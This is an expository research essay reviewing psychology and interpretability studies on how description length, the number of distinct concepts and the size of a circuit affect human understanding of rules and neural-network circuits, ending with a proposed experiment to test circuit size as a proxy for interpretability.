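The table shows six types of concept that psychologists had studied since 1961. Each uses three features, a, b and c. The corrected lengths come from later researchers, who found shorter formulas for two of the types.

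| Type | The rule in words | Feldman's length | Corrected length | How hard people find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Not a | 1 | 1 | Easiest |
| II | Both a and b, or neither | 4 | 4 | Second easiest |
| III | If c, then not b; otherwise not a | 6 | 4 | About the same as IV and V |
| IV | At most one of the three | 6 | 5 | About the same as III and V |
| V | a exactly when both b and c | 6 | 6 | About the same as III and IV |
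| VI | None or exactly two of the three | 10 | 10 | Hardest |

Every type has four members and four non-members, so a plain list of the members always takes 12 terms. The types differ only in how much one can shorten that list.

Across all 41 types of concept, accuracy fell as the shortest formula got longer. People also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also explained how people learn two-dimensional categories well.

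Goodwin and Johnson-Laird reviewed the objections to Feldman's law in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013). The corrected lengths predict difficulty much worse than the original ones. For example, they make types II and III equally long, although people find type II easier. Even with Feldman's original figures, the advantage of small groups accounted for almost 20 percentage points of the variation, leaving only about 30 for length.

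Goodwin and Johnson-Laird favour a theory that Johnson-Laird helped develop, which counts the separate cases a person must keep in mind after dropping irrelevant features. It explains 57% of the variation in Feldman's data. Feldman's later measure of complexity explains about 50%, and one based on the similarity between a concept's members explains 42%. So it matters how compactly a person can represent a concept, but the length of the shortest formula may be the wrong measure of this.

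Here too, the length depends on which operators the formula may use. If it may also use an "or" that means "one or the other but not both", the hardest type in the table needs only three terms, fewer than type III. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) finds the shortest formulas for all 65,536 concepts that four yes-or-no features allow, and the distribution of their lengths also changes greatly with the permitted operators.

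People's descriptions often use a richer vocabulary than Feldman's formulas. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe an experiment in which participants worked out how three switches controlled a light. Only 2% of the participants' descriptions were the shortest possible formulas. Every theory predicted that one particular concept would be difficult, but people found it easy because they noticed that the light came on when the switches were "all on or all off". That rule takes six terms when written with only "and", "or" and "not".

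Experiments can help decide which vocabulary to use when measuring description length. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, had 1,596 people work out the meaning of an invented word from labelled sets of shapes, with 108 concepts tested in all. They then looked for the set of basic operations that best predicted people's guesses, assuming that people prefer rules that are short in their own mental vocabulary. The best set was rich and included operations such as "all" and "there exists". Interpretability researchers could use the same approach to choose a code for measuring the length of explanations, instead of assigning 8 or 16 bits to each part by convention.

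### Longer explanations take more time to use

Feldman's participants had to discover a rule, whereas someone reading a finished explanation has to apply one. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested people's ability to apply rules. Participants read rules for choosing food or medicine for an alien, such as one that called for dairy or vegetables when it was rainy and the alien was grumpy. The study used aliens to keep people from relying on what they already knew.

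Participants answered three kinds of question: what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether changing one fact would change the answer. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and analysed the results of 367, excluding the others mainly because they failed the practice questions.

They varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of options in each line's output (2 or 5) and how often each condition appeared. They also varied the number of new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that the rules use more than once. A rule set could either name such a concept and define it on a separate line or repeat the conditions each time.

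The table shows the estimated effect of each change on how long people took to answer correctly and on their ratings of difficulty (from 1, very easy, to 5, very hard). The first number in each cell is for medicine and the second is for food.

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds | Change in difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 / 1.0 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| One more output option per line | 2.4 / 1.6 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
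| One more new concept | 6.0 / 5.9 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −13 / −7.9 | −0.23 / −0.12 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 / 0.9 | 0.06 / 0.07 |

Shortening an explanation from ten lines to two therefore saved only about 8 or 9 seconds, while reducing the number of new concepts from five to one saved about 24. New concepts had statistically clear effects for both food and medicine, but repetition had no clear effects for either. Length had a clear effect on time for only one of the two. The paper's text says this was food, but the figures in its table point to medicine.

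*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of Lage and colleagues' study, compares naming a concept to naming a node in a neural network. In Lage and colleagues' results, one new concept took as much time as five or six extra lines. If the comparison holds, the number of different ideas in a circuit should matter more to a reader than the number of edges. A circuit of 100 neurons that all do the same job could then be easier to read than one of 12 neurons that each do something different.

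### Predicting what a model will do

Time is a limited measure of understanding, since a slow reader may still understand everything. The evidence on whether people can predict a system's output is mixed. Lage and colleagues found that none of their changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They think this is because they told people to prioritize accuracy over speed, so those with harder rules took longer instead of making more mistakes.

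In a series of experiments described in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed 3,800 participants models that predicted house prices. The models behaved identically but used either two or eight inputs, and their workings were either visible or hidden. Participants were best at predicting the output of the two-input model with visible workings.

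This is the clearest evidence that smallness helps people predict a model. It may not conflict with Lage and colleagues' result, because someone with a list of rules can look for the line that applies and ignore the others, while someone predicting a price may have to combine all the inputs. Understanding a circuit is usually more like predicting a price. *Circuit Condensation* reports that edges affect one another even in circuits with only three edges.

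The size of the whole network seems to matter less when people study one unit at a time. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine image models on more than 1,900 people. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and images that barely did, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

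People got about 80% right for all nine models when the examples were real photographs. The smallest model, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million parameters and the largest had 89 million. The largest model's units were slightly harder to understand than GoogLeNet's, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size because the models also differed in design and, in some cases, training data.

Units that respond to fewer images were no easier to understand either. This seems to conflict with Korznikov and colleagues' finding that neurons were much easier to describe in a model with few active neurons. Both results could be right, because Zimmermann and colleagues compared units within ordinary networks, whereas Korznikov and colleagues trained a network to be sparse. What is easy for the language model in Korznikov and colleagues' study may also differ from what is easy for people.

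Zimmermann and colleagues also found that scores depended heavily on the choice of test images. In the main experiment, the new images were those with the most extreme activations. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply. People who seemed to understand a unit had learned what activates it most, but knew much less about its ordinary behaviour.

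### Noticing when a model is wrong

People often want to understand a model so that they can catch its mistakes. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, showing people how the model worked made them worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. It also didn't make them better at following the model when doing so would have helped.

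The harm came from showing people the model's workings, not from adding inputs. If information overload was the cause, a smaller model might do less harm, but that is a guess. The experiments do show that making a model's output easier to predict doesn't always make its mistakes easier to catch. A researcher who tested only prediction would have concluded that the small, visible model was the best one to give people.

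A small explanation can also leave out too much to reveal mistakes. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study of a recommendation system in which people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how the system worked. They also cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret.

Circuits can also fail to reproduce a model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compared the full GPT-2 small model with several of its circuits for indirect object identification, including Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of the prompts it got wrong. Someone who understood such a circuit perfectly would therefore still fail to predict most of the model's mistakes.

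Adding some of the missing attention heads to one circuit raised its agreement with the model on mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1%, and barely changed its agreement on correct answers. The larger circuit is therefore better for learning when the model will fail, provided it isn't too large to follow. The experiment had no human participants, so nobody knows whether people could use the extra heads.

### Feeling that one understands

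People tend to rate short explanations more favourably. Lage and colleagues' participants rated longer rule sets as harder to use, even though they answered just as accurately with them. Their ratings followed their response times much more closely than their accuracy. Payment may partly explain this, since participants who finished sooner earned more per hour.

This is a reason to be cautious about researchers' impressions of small circuits, including Gao and colleagues' readings of their sparse models. A circuit that takes ten minutes to read will probably feel clearer than one that takes a day, whether or not it describes the model more accurately. Drori's misleading circuits also looked readable.

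### What carries over from rules to circuits

The main obstacle to applying these results to circuits is that the words in a rule already have meanings, while someone has to work out what a circuit's nodes represent. Lage and colleagues' participants knew what "rainy" means and had a dictionary listing which foods count as dairy. Working out what each node represents may take much longer than following the connections between nodes, and none of the experiments with rules included a comparable step.

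Having to work out what each node means could make size matter more or less for circuits than it does for rules. If each node takes an hour to interpret, 100 nodes take 100 hours, and each node adds far more time than the seconds per line in Lage and colleagues' experiment. But a circuit of 30 nodes with obvious roles could take less time to interpret than one of 12 nodes with obscure roles.

The labels given to parts of a circuit may also be wrong. The rules in these experiments were the whole system, so a participant who followed them correctly always got the right answer. A reader who reasons correctly from a circuit's labels, such as "quote detector", can still be wrong about the model.

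The range of sizes also differs. Ten lines of rules fit on one screen, whereas circuits in dense models can have thousands of edges. Lage and colleagues mention the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. An item can be a familiar group, so CIAFBINSA is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Even the 12-node circuit for closing strings exceeds seven items unless the reader groups some of its nodes. Performance might therefore drop suddenly once a circuit becomes too large to group, and an experiment with ten lines could easily miss this.

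Some lessons seem likely to carry over to circuits. Researchers should measure time, prediction, error-spotting and confidence separately, because these measures can give different results. They should also expect the number of different ideas to matter at least as much as the number of parts. But the effect sizes in these experiments are of little use for estimating how the difference between 9 edges and 144 affects understanding.

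### How to test the proxy directly

The most obvious experiment would give one group of people circuits from a weight-sparse model and another group circuits for the same tasks from a dense model. It could use Gao and colleagues' 20 tasks. The experiment would show whether sparse training helps people understand the circuits, but not whether the circuits' smaller size is the reason, because the sparse model's nodes may also be easier to interpret.

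To isolate the effect of size, researchers could use two circuits of different sizes from the same network that pass the same test of faithfulness. Searches already produce such pairs. *Circuit Condensation* reports a case in which its method kept 12 edges although three were enough. A larger difference in size would be better, and researchers should check that the larger circuit isn't just the smaller one with useless parts added, since participants might quickly learn to ignore those parts.

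Experiments should test circuits of each size with and without a verified description of every node. If smaller circuits are easier to understand only when the descriptions are missing, their advantage is having fewer nodes to interpret. If they are still easier when people have the descriptions, following the connections must be difficult in itself.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, present a benchmark of 84 partly artificial circuits with 163 components annotated with descriptions. That is only about two components per circuit, so the benchmark would be useful for training participants but couldn't provide the large circuits.

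A fifth group should see examples of the model's inputs and outputs but no circuit. Without this group, researchers couldn't tell whether a participant had learned something from the circuit or could have guessed it from the task.

Participants would then predict what the full model does on new prompts. If the model is right 95% of the time, someone who ignores the circuit and answers each prompt correctly will match the model on 95% of prompts. Half of the prompts should therefore be ones that the model gets wrong, so that this strategy scores only 50%. Participants should also predict what happens when researchers ablate a given node, which is hard to guess without understanding the mechanism.

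The researchers would record how long participants take and ask how confident they are before revealing any answers. They could also give some participants a small circuit that doesn't reflect the model, like the ones Drori found. If these participants are as confident as the others but predict the model less well, that would show that small circuits can create a false sense of understanding.

The experiment needn't be enormous. Suppose people predict the model correctly 80% of the time with small circuits and 70% with large ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

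(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290 independent answers.

Answers from the same person aren't independent, so the study needs more of them. If each person answers 20 questions and the correlation between their answers is 0.1, the number of answers needed per group grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 841. That is roughly 42 people per group, or 210 for all five groups. The total would have to be higher if results vary a lot between tasks. The researchers should also use many tasks so that one unusually clear circuit can't determine the result.

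Finding suitable participants would be harder than finding enough of them. Even a specialist may need a day per circuit without descriptions of the nodes, so the two groups that don't get descriptions might have to be smaller or work on simpler networks. The groups with descriptions could probably finish in an hour or two after some training.

The same data could also show which measure of size best predicts people's scores. The researchers would count the edges, nodes and different node roles in each circuit, calculate its description length in bits, and test how well each measure predicts scores on circuits left out of the analysis. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that the number of different roles would do better than the number of edges. If so, training a model to reuse the same few kinds of part would be a more direct way to make it understandable than training it to have fewer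 edges.
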